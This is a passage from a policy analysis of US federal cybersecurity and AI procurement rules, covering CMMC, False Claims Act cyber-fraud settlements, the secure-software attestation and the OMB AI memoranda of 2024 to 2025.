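Two more surveys came out just after the suspension, from CyberSheath and from Kiteworks, which sells software for handling sensitive files. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reported as the main finding that companies had grown more confident in their compliance while their evidence for it lagged. A third survey, by the assessment firm Redspin, found that most respondents were still working towards Level 2 certification or already had it (MeriTalk, *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*). Companies that answer an assessment firm's survey are probably more committed to certification than the rest. Still, the finding suggests that an announced requirement can lead companies to invest before it takes effect, and that some will continue after the government suspends it.

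Nobody has shown how many thefts the clauses prevented. In January and February 2018, weeks after the deadline for meeting SP 800-171, Chinese government hackers took 614 gigabytes of material from a contractor that worked on undersea warfare for the Navy, according to *The Washington Post*. The material included plans for a new anti-ship missile. The contractor kept the data on its unclassified network, the kind of system the clause was meant to protect.

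### Fraud settlements

The Justice Department started a Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative in October 2021 to apply the False Claims Act to cybersecurity promises. Five settlements with defence contractors and universities show what kinds of misstatement it pursues:

| Recipient | Settled | Amount | What it had allegedly misstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne, a maker of rocket engines | July 2022 | $9 million | How far it met the security terms of its defence and NASA contracts |
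| Penn State University | October 2024 | $1.25 million | When it would close known security gaps affecting 15 defence and NASA contracts |
| MORSECORP, a defence technology firm | March 2025 | $4.6 million | Its score, which it gave as 104 |
| Raytheon and Nightwing, which had bought part of its business | May 2025 | $8.4 million | The security of an internal system, used on 29 defence contracts, that had no security plan |
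| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | September 2025 | $875,000 | A score of 98 for a campus-wide network that did not exist |

MORSECORP admitted the facts of its case. It posted a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired told it that the true score was −142 because it had implemented only 22 percent of the requirements. The company left 104 in the government's database until June 2023, three months after receiving a federal subpoena. The consultant's report made the case unusually easy to prove, which might discourage other companies from commissioning honest assessments. But the report also gave MORSECORP a chance to correct its score at little cost, and the company did not take it.

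Georgia Tech's case shows how a contractor can report a good cybersecurity score without measuring a real system. The university reported a single score for its whole campus, but it had no campus-wide system, and the government said the score described a fictitious one. The government also said the lab that did the defence work had no antivirus software until December 2021. An AI developer could similarly submit test results for a model other than the one it runs for the agency.

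All five cases began with an insider. The whistleblowers included Aerojet's former head of cybersecurity, who received $2.61 million, and the former chief information officer of Penn State's applied research laboratory, who received $250,000. The settlements total about $24 million over a little more than three years, in a market of some 200,000 suppliers. A company that overstates its score therefore faces a small chance of paying a lot, and that chance depends mostly on whether a well-informed employee is willing to sue.

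The cases leave open whether a cybersecurity requirement is material to the government's decision to pay if the government knows a contractor falls short and pays anyway. Aerojet argued that its security gaps could not have mattered because it had disclosed some of them and the government still bought its engines. A federal judge in California left that question to a jury, but the parties settled on the second day of the trial. Georgia Tech also settled before a court could decide its defences. Because agencies know that many contractors fall short on cybersecurity, a company that litigates to the end may persuade a court that the requirement was not material.

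A further settlement is closer to what an AI clause might require. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million over claims that it had sold agencies machines whose software had security weaknesses, while stating that the software met recognised standards. The government did not have to show that anyone had broken into a machine. The case concerned the safety of a product, as would a duty to test a language model before selling it.

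In the other case, New York State used federal money to pay Guidehouse, a consultancy, to run a website where tenants could apply for emergency rent aid. Guidehouse gave much of the technical work to Nan McKay and Associates. The contract required security testing before launch, but the companies opened the site in June 2021 without completing the tests. The state shut it about 12 hours later because applicants' personal details had appeared online. In 2024 the companies admitted that they had not completed the tests and paid $11.3 million between them.

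The suspension of CMMC has not reduced this risk. Robinson, Jefcoat and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Defense Contractors Should Know About DOD's Suspension of CMMC Phase 2* that companies remain exposed under the False Claims Act. The department now relies mainly on signed self-assessments, so whistleblowers and prosecutors will have to find most of the violations that independent assessors would have caught.

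### Costs, small firms and the shortage of assessors

Government estimates of the cost of certification differ by a factor of five. In its 2024 rule, the Defense Department estimated that an assessment by an outside firm would cost up to $117,768, or about $105,000 for a small company. The SBA estimated that certification could cost a small firm as much as $593,800, a figure that the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) cites as a main reason for the suspension.

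The estimates probably differ partly because they cover different costs. The department counted the cost of preparing for and passing an assessment, but not the cost of putting the 110 measures in place, because contractors had been required to do that since 2017. By that reasoning, a company facing a bill of half a million dollars was mostly paying late for something it had already promised. But the company still has to pay the full bill, and a small firm with one defence contract may decide that the contract is not worth it.

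Department of War chief information officer Kirsten Davies said that the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) requirements drove away many small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the department's suppliers. Outside certification had not yet become mandatory when she said this, so any company that left did so in anticipation or because a larger customer had asked for a certificate early. The number of small suppliers was already falling long before CMMC. GAO found in 2021 that 43 percent fewer small businesses received defence contracts in fiscal 2020 than in 2011. CMMC may have added to that decline, but it cannot have caused most of it.

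The shortage of assessors is easier to demonstrate. GAO reported that in December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors, 290 of them qualified to lead an assessment. If 35 percent of about 200,000 suppliers needed an outside assessment every three years, about 23,000 assessments would be needed each year. That is about 250 per firm, or one every working day, and 80 per lead assessor. ACRA's *Share Your Comments About CMMC Compliance*, from a trade association for heritage consultants, describes the Defense Department's case as more than 100,000 companies waiting for about 100 assessors.

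Department officials told GAO that they had not planned for a shortage because it was outside their control, and that they could waive the requirement if necessary. GAO replied that frequent waivers would defeat the purpose of the programme. The department had also made the shortage harder to fix quickly by requiring government assessors to certify an assessment firm's own network at Level 2 before the firm can work. In December 2025, another 14 firms were waiting for that check.

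The Cyber AB, the private body that accredits the assessors, responded to the suspension by arguing that nothing can replace an independent check. It has an obvious interest in keeping those checks, but the audits and fraud cases support its view that self-assessment alone did not work. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), whose members sold the government over $170 billion of goods and services in fiscal 2025, backed the suspension. Universities asked for more flexible requirements and easier access to the department's experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*).

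An AI requirement aimed only at companies that build the most powerful models would avoid most of these problems. There are perhaps one or two dozen such developers, all able to afford an assessment, and a few competent teams could examine them all. The shortage would return if agencies required an independent assessment from every contractor that uses an AI system, because that could include most of the 200,000 companies in the defence supply chain. Standards also go out of date faster in AI, where a six-year-old list of tests would be nearly useless. The department was still enforcing the 2020 version of SP 800-171 in 2026, although NIST had replaced it in May 2024. According to GAO, updating the assessors' training and examinations alone could take up to a year.

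### The secure-software attestation

CMMC protects government information on a supplier's computers but sets few requirements for the quality of the product the supplier delivers. Software products came under a separate policy after Russian spies entered federal networks through a SolarWinds software update. In May 2021, President Biden ordered agencies to buy only securely developed software, and OMB issued a memorandum implementing the order in September 2022. Agencies had to collect a signed form from each software producer before using its product, with exceptions for freely available open-source software and older software that had not changed much.

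The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the form, which was a few pages long, in March 2024. The company's chief executive or an authorised deputy attested that the company built its software in a secure environment, made a good-faith effort to keep its source code trustworthy, tracked where its components came from, and checked for weaknesses before release. A company that could not attest to all four groups of practices could submit a plan for fixing the gaps, and a company could instead choose to submit an accredited assessor's report. Agencies were to collect the forms for critical software by June 2024 and for all other software by September.

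The policy no longer applies across the government. In January 2025 Biden ordered a stricter version that would also have required companies to submit evidence CISA could verify, but President Trump cancelled those parts that June. In January 2026 OMB withdrew the memoranda that had required the form, calling the process unproven and burdensome. Each agency now decides what assurance to demand based on the risk, and may still ask for the form.

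The attestation requirement for critical software lasted about 19 months. The FAR clause that would have made it a standard contract term was still unfinished, so OMB could remove the requirement with a single memorandum. The 72-hour reporting rule has survived three changes of president, largely because it is in the defence acquisition regulations and in a very large number of signed contracts. No public evaluation shows whether the attestation made software more secure, and 19 months was probably too short to tell.

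The attestation resembles the most likely first version of an AI safety duty, in which a developer signs a form stating that it has tested its model. Its four groups of practices were so general that almost any competent software company could sign honestly. The form was therefore easy to complete, but it would rarely lead a company to change anything. The SP 800-171 score requires much more detail, and prosecutors found it easier to prove that a specific number was false.

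### Cybersecurity conditions on state governments

In the 2021 infrastructure act, Congress created an ordinary grant, the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, to encourage better security in state and local governments. The program offered $1 billion over four years, divided among the states by formula. To receive the money, a state had to form a planning committee and submit a cybersecurity plan for CISA's approval. It also had to pass at least 80 percent of the money to local governments and contribute a share of the costs, which rose from 10 percent in the first year to 40 percent in the last.

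The plan had to cover 16 subjects and specific practices, including multifactor authentication, encryption, backups and an end to default passwords. Recipients also had to sign up for free CISA scans of their internet-facing systems and complete a yearly questionnaire about their security. States had to plan for good practices and start adopting them, but there was no deadline for every town to finish. A state that refused lost only the new money, and South Dakota refused under Governor Kristi Noem.

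GAO reviewed the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program in April 2025. By August 2024 the Department of Homeland Security had provided 33 states and territories with about $172 million for 839 projects, such as new authentication tools, staff training and replacement of old equipment. The review described the projects but did not measure whether attacks on the recipients had become less successful. State officials worried about how they would pay for the new tools once the grants ended. The program's original authorisation ran out in September 2025.

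States must meet stricter security conditions to get some federal data. State tax departments rely on Internal Revenue Service (IRS) records to find people who under-report their income, and benefits agencies use some of the same records to check eligibility. Federal tax law lets the IRS share these records only with agencies that protect them, and IRS Publication 1075 sets out the detailed rules. An agency must report on its safeguards every year, allow inspections about every three years, file plans to correct any failures, and notify the IRS within 24 hours of a suspected leak. The IRS can stop sending data to an agency that does not comply.

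Police forces that search the FBI's national files on warrants and stolen cars must follow its security policy, which has required multifactor authentication for access to criminal-justice data since October 2024. Auditors visit every three years. Private companies that handle the data for a police force must sign the FBI's security addendum, so the policy binds vendors directly, whatever each state writes into its contracts. A federal funding condition on AI could require a similar addendum from vendors of benefits software.

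States that break these conditions don't lose grant money, but they can lose access to the data. The conditions are hard to refuse because a state could hardly collect income tax or run a police force without that data. Cutting off access is also a hard penalty to use, since doing so to a police force would endanger the public. Inspectors instead rely on repeated visits and correction plans, which require permanent staff at both the federal agency and the state.

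The main weakness evaluators found was poor coordination. In 2020, GAO compared the security rules of the IRS, the FBI, the Social Security Administration and the Medicare and Medicaid agency. All four drew on NIST's catalogue, but 49 to 79 percent of their requirements set specific values that conflicted with another agency's. They differed, for example, on how many failed logins should lock a user's account. State security officers had to answer overlapping questions from separate teams of inspectors, and many told GAO that this took time and money. If federal agencies each wrote their own testing rule for AI, a state that used one system for Medicaid, food aid and unemployment claims could have to test it three times against three different error rates.

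## The first federal AI purchasing rules, 2020 to January 2025

The secure-software form covered ordinary code. For AI, the government began with general principles and took almost four years to reach contract terms. President Trump's December 2020 order, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (White House, 2020), set nine principles for civilian agencies, including that AI be accurate, secure, understandable to experts and regularly monitored. The principles applied to systems that agencies bought as well as those they built, but the order contained no contract clause for agencies to use. Each agency also had to list its AI uses every year, publish the list, and fix or retire any system that broke the principles.

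In the AI in Government Act, passed later that month, Congress gave OMB 270 days to tell agencies how to buy and use AI. OMB published its final guidance in March 2024, two and a half years late. The Advancing American AI Act of December 2022 gave OMB a year to find a way to ensure that AI contracts followed the guidance and protected privacy and civil rights. The contracts also had to settle who owned the data and address how to secure training data and algorithms against tampering. Congress left the wording to OMB. The contract provision expires in December 2027, according to the notes in the U.S. Code.

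President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 gave OMB a new deadline of 150 days to issue guidance with compulsory safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety. OMB published a draft two days after the order and received 208 written comments, according to OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). It issued the final memorandum, M-24-10, on the 150th day. In September 2024, it issued a second memorandum, M-24-18, on purchasing.

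Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, according to the U.S. Code, and OMB replaced both memoranda that April.

### Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI

The first memorandum, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), reserved its strictest duties for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. AI was rights-impacting if its output was a principal basis for a decision that seriously affected someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to essential services such as health care. It was safety-impacting if its output could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or valuable government assets. For each category, OMB listed 14 purposes that agencies had to presume qualified, and medical diagnosis was on both lists.

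Software that only follows rules written by people did not count as AI, so a filter that flags every claim with a foreign address was exempt. A simple statistical model trained on past claims was covered.

The categories depended on how an agency used a system, regardless of how powerful it was. An agency could use the most capable language model available to summarise meetings without triggering any of these duties, even if the same model could help someone make a biological weapon. M-24-10 also excluded national security systems, and intelligence agencies did not have to follow the safeguards.

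### A fraud model, step by step

For example, a federal agency might have bought a model to score each disability claim for signs of fraud, with staff suspending payment when the score was high. Detecting fraud against government services was on the rights-impacting list, so the agency would have had to follow nine general practices and six more that applied only to rights-impacting AI.

The agency would begin with an impact assessment, a written account of what the model is for, what it should achieve and who it could harm. It would also have to document the training data. This matters for a fraud model because the data usually come from past investigations. If investigators looked mainly at claims from poor neighbourhoods, the model will tend to find fraud there. If the vendor refused to hand over the data, the agency would have to get a good enough description of them.

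Next, the agency had to test the model under conditions as close as possible to real use. It could run the model on recent claims whose outcomes it already knew. An agency without access to the code could send queries to the vendor's service and study the answers, or give the vendor test cases and collect the results.

Even a seemingly accurate model can do badly in such a test. Suppose 10,000 of a million claims are fraudulent, and the model catches 80 percent of them but also flags 2 percent of honest claims. It would flag 8,000 fraudulent claims and 19,800 honest ones, so 71 percent of the flagged claims would be honest. OMB told agencies not to use a system unless testing showed it would work and that they could keep its risks low enough, but it set no maximum error rate. An agency could have accepted this result if it thought the savings justified it.

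Someone who had not helped develop the model then had to review the assessment and the test results. OMB called this an independent evaluation, but the reviewer did not have to repeat the tests and could be the agency's own chief AI officer, a post every agency had to create. This was a weaker check than the outside assessment planned for defence contractors.

Because the model affected rights, the agency also had to check whether it performed worse for some groups and look for data that could stand in for race or age, such as a postcode. If the agency could not adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the model for decisions. It also had to consult affected communities, though not the people under investigation.

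Once the model was running, the agency had to watch for declining accuracy, train its staff to question the scores, and repeat the real-world test at least once a year. It had to tell claimants when the model contributed to a decision against them, although it could delay the notice during an active investigation. Claimants could appeal to a human where practicable. For most rights-impacting systems, people could also ask for a human to handle their case from the start, but OMB exempted systems used solely to detect fraud.

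### Extensions, waivers and other ways out

Agencies had to complete these steps by December 1, 2024, or stop using the system. They had three ways to avoid that.

| Route | Who decided | Ground | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | OMB | The agency could not feasibly comply in time | One year, with no renewal; requests due before October 15, 2024 |
| Waiver | The agency's chief AI officer | Compliance would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work | No fixed end, but the agency had to recertify it every year |
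| Finding that the system was outside the category | The agency's chief AI officer | The system did not meet the definition, despite being on a list | Reassessment if the system or its use changed significantly |

The third route was the easiest to abuse. The benefits agency could argue that the fraud score only determined which files investigators opened first, and so was not a principal basis for any decision. The agency might be right, but investigators who open only high-scoring files will find fraud only in those files. OMB did require the chief AI officer to support such a finding with a documented risk assessment and to report it within 30 days.

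The chief AI officer was also responsible for promoting AI within the agency. To limit the conflict of interest, OMB barred these officers from delegating such decisions and told agencies to publish a summary of each one where the law allowed. Publishing these summaries was the main safeguard, since M-24-10 created no rights for the public. A claimant whose payments stopped because of an untested model could not sue the agency for violating the memorandum.

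### What contracts had to contain

M-24-10 bound agencies, but vendors often held the information agencies needed to comply. OMB at first suggested that agencies ask vendors to cooperate voluntarily. In its second memorandum, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), OMB told agencies to write that cooperation into contracts.

OMB's guidance on buying AI is dated September 24, 2024, but the White House announced it on October 3 in *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024). Agencies then had four weeks to identify every contract connected with rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI, and another month to bring those contracts into line. A vendor of a commercial product could refuse the new terms, but the agency then had to stop using the product if it could not carry out the required practices without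 the vendor's help.

| What the agency was buying | Terms it had to include | Terms that OMB recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Any covered AI | Who owns the data and intellectual property; how the vendor handles data | A permanent ban on training commercial models with agency data; notice before the vendor adds AI features |
| Rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI | Documents the agency needed for the minimum practices; access for testing; incident reports, where practicable | Performance standards for each new version, and a return to the old version if the new one fails |
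| Generative AI for general use across an agency | Identifying marks on realistic AI-made images, audio and video; records of training and testing; measures against harmful output | Tests covering nine kinds of risk |
| Biometric identification | The terms for rights-impacting AI, if the use was in that category | Proof of accuracy across groups; government evaluation of facial recognition; detailed logs |

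The contract for the fraud model would have had to let the agency test the model on the agency's own data. As far as practicable, the vendor was not to see those data, because it could use them to train the model to pass the test. The contract also could not have barred the agency from publishing its test methods and results, as some software licences do.

The vendor also had to report serious incidents and malfunctions, in most cases within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had happened. The Defense Department gives contractors the same time to report a cyber incident. But OMB required this term only "to the greatest extent practicable", allowed the deadline to vary with severity, and let each agency decide what counted as serious. Its examples included deaths, property damage and harm to people's rights, but not the theft of a model's weights.

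Agencies could not list in advance every use of chatbots and similar tools bought for general use, so OMB attached requirements to the product itself. Vendors had to document how they had trained and evaluated the model. They also had to provide the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and explain what they had done about any problems. OMB encouraged agencies to ask for tests of whether the model would reveal information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Agencies could accept test records from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a government body, as part of the evidence.

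These terms were the closest the government had come to requiring AI safety measures by contract, but they only made a vendor hand over its test results, not run any particular test or reach any particular score. The incident-reporting term applied only to rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, so the maker of an agency's general-purpose chatbot might have to document its red-teaming but not report a later failure.

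OMB's advice on biometrics was more specific because agencies had clearer standards to draw on. NIST already ran public tests of facial recognition, and OMB recommended that vendors submit their systems to them. It also recommended that a face search return a list of candidates with similarity scores, leaving out weak matches, so that an investigator would see that the top match was uncertain. OMB wrote that agencies "should" include these terms, so an agency could leave them out without violating the memorandum.

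OMB's guidance was also weak on resellers. It told agencies to consider asking vendors for the version, capabilities and safeguards of the underlying model, but only as far as the vendor had that information. A consultancy that built a fraud tool on another company's model could truthfully say it did not know these details. A mandatory flow-down clause would have required the consultancy to obtain them.

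M-24-18 did not cover common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests spellings, or AI that a contractor chose to use incidentally in its own work. For contracts outside the high-risk categories, the new terms applied to solicitations and renewals from March 23, 2025, according to Crowell's *OMB Releases Guidance to Advance Federal AI Acquisition* (2024). OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) replaced those terms about two weeks later, so most of the generative AI terms had almost no time to reach signed contracts.

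### How many systems met the deadline

GAO reported in December 2023 that 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had listed a total of about 1,200 current and planned AI uses in their early inventories, but only five had given complete information about every use.

The 2024 inventory was the first to include information about risk. The combined list that the government published that December included more than 1,700 uses from 37 agencies, over twice the previous year's total. The agencies classed 227 of these, about one in eight, as rights-impacting or safety-impacting. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies did not have to list their individual uses.

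OMB granted extensions for many of the 227, so a large share of the riskiest systems did not have to follow every practice by December 1. Homeland Security, one of the agencies that described their progress in detail, said most of its deployed systems in the two categories complied and a handful had extensions. Agencies judged their own compliance, and the inventories do not show how well they tested their systems. The inventories are therefore a better guide to how many risky systems agencies reported than to how many were safe.

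In a 2025 review of 11 agencies, GAO found that the number of AI uses they listed had almost doubled in a year, from 571 to 1,110, while generative AI uses had risen from 32 to 282. Officials told GAO that they struggled to comply with federal policies and to find enough technical staff and money.

The practices had been mandatory for seven weeks when Trump revoked Order 14110. Three days later the White House (2025) ordered a review of everything agencies had done under the order. The revocation did not cancel the memoranda, because Congress had separately required OMB to issue guidance on AI and update it every two years for a decade. The new administration could rewrite the safeguards but could not lawfully leave agencies without guidance.

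### What the government asked of states

States make many of the decisions that most affect people who depend on public benefits. Between 2013 and 2015, an automated system at Michigan's unemployment agency wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. Yet M-24-10 covered only AI that federal agencies used or that others used on their behalf. If a state bought the same fraud model as a federal benefits agency, the memorandum did not require the state to test it.

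OMB could have pushed agencies to extend the practices through grants, but a footnote in its memorandum only encouraged them to consider, where the law allowed, including the practices in their criteria for awarding federal aid. Agencies could have done so in some discretionary grants, but they would have needed Congress to act before doing so in the large formula programmes that pay most benefits.

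Executive Order 14110 required the two departments that fund most of these programmes to advise states. The health secretary had to publish a plan for automated systems in state benefits programmes. The plan was meant to encourage regular checks for unjust denials, notice to claimants that a system was in use, and appeals to a human. The agriculture secretary had to issue guidance on similar points, including when a state should notify the department that it was using an algorithm and how auditors could examine the reasoning behind a single decision.

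Both departments published their documents on April 29, 2024. *AI Powered SNAP Modernization* (2024), by APHSA, the association of state human-services agencies, says they offer recommendations, support and examples of higher-risk and lower-risk uses. The Agriculture Department adapted OMB's categories for states, but a state that ignored the advice and tested nothing did not risk losing federal money as a result.

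States did have some binding duties under older law. The federal government funds the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, and states run it. Federal law requires state employees hired under a merit system to decide who qualifies, so a state cannot hand that decision to a vendor's model. In a January 2024 memorandum to states, *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP*, the U.S. Department of Agriculture encouraged them to adopt automation and AI within such limits.

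The department reissued that memorandum in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked Biden's order. USDA's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) still encourages states to automate within the law. The merit-system rule did not depend on Biden's order, because Congress had written it into the statute that funds the programme.

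## The AI purchasing memoranda of 2025

President Trump replaced Biden's order on AI with a short one, Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It made sustaining America's "global AI dominance" federal policy and gave OMB 60 days to bring Biden's two memoranda into line. The order did not identify which safeguards conflicted with this policy, so OMB had to decide what to keep. On April 3, ten days late, OMB replaced the memoranda with M-25-21, on how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, on how they buy it.

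The administration wanted agencies to adopt AI faster. In a statement released with the memoranda (White House, 2025), Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed agencies' slow progress on unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated purchasing processes. In M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, the Office of Management and Budget (2025) told agencies to limit their AI risk policies to the fewest requirements needed for trustworthy use.

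### High-impact AI

OMB replaced the rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories with a single category, high-impact AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects matters such as civil rights, access to housing or credit, health, or critical infrastructure. OMB also listed 15 purposes that agencies must presume are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects and limiting the reach of protected speech. The list includes detecting fraud against government services, so a model that scores disability claims for fraud would still be covered. A chatbot that only summarises meetings would still be exempt, even if it were highly capable.

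Agencies that use high-impact AI must follow seven practices. They must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the system for harm, train its operators, and keep suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also offer human review and appeals to people affected by the system's decisions and take feedback from users and the public. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that they were following these practices, and had to stop using any system that did not comply.

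For the fraud model, testing before use would be much the same as under Biden, and OMB again set no maximum error rate. The later checks are looser. Agencies now set their own schedule for repeat tests, with no yearly minimum. They no longer have to measure whether a model performs worse for some groups, but they must record what the data contain about race, sex and other protected characteristics, assess the likely effect on civil rights, and watch for violations of civil-rights law. An agency could arguably do this without comparing error rates for black and white claimants.

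Claimants lost more, because OMB dropped the duty to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them. It also dropped the option, in most rights-impacting systems, to have a human handle the case from the start. A claimant whose payments stop can still appeal, but if she does not know that a score prompted the decision, she cannot argue that the score was wrong.

The internal review is also weaker. In 2024 the reviewer had to establish that the system worked and that its benefits outweighed its risks. Now the reviewer lists any concerns about the impact assessment, and another official reads them and signs to accept the risk. OMB encourages agencies to choose the official accountable for the programme's results to accept the risk. For the fraud model, this might be the manager responsible for recovering improper payments, who has the most to gain from using it. The signature does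 at least identify one person who can be held responsible if the model fails.

### Waivers, pilots and reclassification

OMB kept Biden's waivers almost unchanged, with the same two grounds and yearly recertification. It dropped the one-year extensions but gave every agency a year to comply from the start.

Agencies can now remove a system from the category more easily, because the decision no longer has to come from the chief AI officer or rest on a documented risk assessment. An "appropriate agency official" can make it by notifying the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB receives it only on request. Agencies must still publish a summary of each removal and each waiver, as far as the law allows.

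OMB also exempted pilot programmes of "limited scale and duration" if the chief AI officer approves them. Agencies should still let people opt out of a pilot when possible and follow the seven practices where practicable. OMB did not define "limited", so a benefits agency could run its fraud model in one region for a year and call it a pilot. The agency would be unlikely to let claimants opt out, because those committing fraud would do so.

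### What vendors must agree to

OMB again used a purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, to pass the duties on to vendors. Contracts for high-impact AI must ensure compliance with the seven practices, and agencies should require enough information from vendors to complete the impact assessment.

Contracts must also let the agency monitor the system regularly, for instance every quarter. As in 2024, agencies must evaluate it with their own test data, which the vendor should not see, or closely watch tests that the vendor runs. But OMB reworded the 2024 ban on contracts that stop an agency from disclosing test results. The ban now protects only internal disclosure, so a vendor can ask the agency to keep the results from the public.

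M-25-22 strengthened the rule on training data, which was only a recommendation in 2024. Every agency must now have a process for data rights, and that process should ensure that contracts permanently ban vendors from using the agency's non-public data, or the outputs, to train publicly or commercially available models without the agency's explicit consent. Contract terms must follow that process. For example, the vendor of the fraud model could not use disability claims to improve a version it sells to insurers unless the agency agreed.

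OMB kept Biden's concern with vendor lock-in, which happens when switching suppliers becomes too expensive. Its listed protections include training agency staff to run the system, letting the agency move its data and models elsewhere, giving it rights to code written under the contract, and making pricing transparent. These terms also affect safety, because an agency cannot credibly threaten to drop a vendor over a failed test if it has no way to replace that vendor.

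The 2025 memoranda added a preference for American AI. Agencies are to maximise their use of AI "developed and produced in the United States", as far as the law allows. OMB gave American AI products no price advantage and did not define them, so purchasing officials would have to decide, for example, whether an American company's product built on a Chinese open-weight model qualifies.

As in 2024, the purchasing rules exclude common commercial products with embedded AI, an exception Congress wrote into the Advancing American AI Act. Officials must ask whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. A word processor that people buy mainly for its AI fails the second test. An office suite is harder to classify if its maker adds a chatbot halfway through the contract. OMB told agencies only to consider requiring notice of new AI features,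 so an agency might not learn of the chatbot until employees see it.

Summaries of M-25-22 differ on when it took effect, but its wording settles the date. The memorandum covers any contract that results from a solicitation issued "on or after" the 180th day after April 3, 2025, which was September 30, 2025. It also covers any option to renew or extend an existing contract that an agency exercises on or after October 1. A contract signed months later under a solicitation issued on September 29 therefore stays outside the rules until the agency exercises such an option. Agencies had until December 29 to update their purchasing procedures, so for three months officials could be applying the rules before their agency's procedures reflected them.

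### What survived the change of administration

The White House presented the new memoranda as a fundamental shift from Biden's approach, according to the Benton Institute's *Fact Sheet*. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* reached roughly the opposite conclusion. Legal experts cited in Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy* thought the memoranda took a distinct approach but built on themes from earlier administrations.

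| | M-24-10 (use, March 2024) | M-24-18 (buying, September 2024) | M-25-21 (use, April 2025) | M-25-22 (buying, April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Agencies' AI; strictest duties for rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses | Purchased AI; extra terms for those uses, general-use generative AI and biometrics | Agencies' AI; strictest duties for high-impact uses | Purchased AI; extra terms for high-impact uses |
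| Testing | Real-world test before use and at least once a year | Vendor gives access for testing; makers of general-use generative AI also supply red-teaming results | Test before use; later tests on the agency's own schedule | Agency tests offers where practicable and can monitor the system under the contract |
| Independent evaluation | Uninvolved reviewer must find that the system works and is worth its risks | Agency uses its own test data, or gets reproducible results from the vendor | Uninvolved reviewer lists concerns; another official accepts the risk | Agency uses its own test data, or closely monitors the vendor's tests |
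| Incident reporting | No term for vendors | Vendor reports serious incidents in rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI, usually within 72 hours, where practicable | None | None |
| Data terms | Suggests protecting agency data from commercial training | Recommends a permanent ban on such training without consent | Recommends protecting agency data from such training | Agency's process should include a permanent ban, and contracts must follow it |
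| Waivers | Chief AI officer may waive; OMB may extend the deadline by a year | Follows M-24-10 | Chief AI officer may waive; pilots exempt | None of its own |

Brookings is more accurate about how agencies manage their own AI. Agencies kept their chief AI officers, annual inventories, impact assessments and pre-deployment tests. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler 2025) uses the term "intermediate instruments" for governance tools that turn broad principles into structures and procedures. The agencies' procedures outlasted the order that prompted them, partly because Congress had separately required the guidance and the inventories.

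The White House description is more accurate for vendors and the public. OMB dropped notice to claimants, the human alternative, the 72-hour incident term, and all the terms specific to general-use generative AI, including the red-teaming records and the marks on realistic AI-made images. An agency can still negotiate any of these terms into a contract, but OMB no longer expects it to. Instead, OMB promised agencies "playbooks" on generative AI and biometrics and told GSA to set up a repository of sample contract clauses. Only executive-branch agencies can use the repository, so outsiders cannot check which terms it recommends.

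### The order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), which set a different kind of requirement for the models agencies buy. "Woke" is a mostly hostile label for progressive views on race and gender. Trump's examples of woke AI included an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, and a model that said nobody should misgender a person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. He wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private marketplace but should not buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

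The order allows agencies to buy a large language model (LLM) only if it was developed according to two "unbiased AI principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan and bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

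OMB issued the instructions in December, three weeks late, in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). They apply to every LLM an agency buys, even a chatbot that only summarises meetings. The main exceptions are national security systems and models agencies obtain free under an open-source licence. Solicitations issued after December 11, 2025 must include the new terms, and agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their policies. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

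Agencies must ask every LLM vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model;
- a model, system or data card, a summary that usually covers training, known risks and test scores;
- guides or tutorials for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

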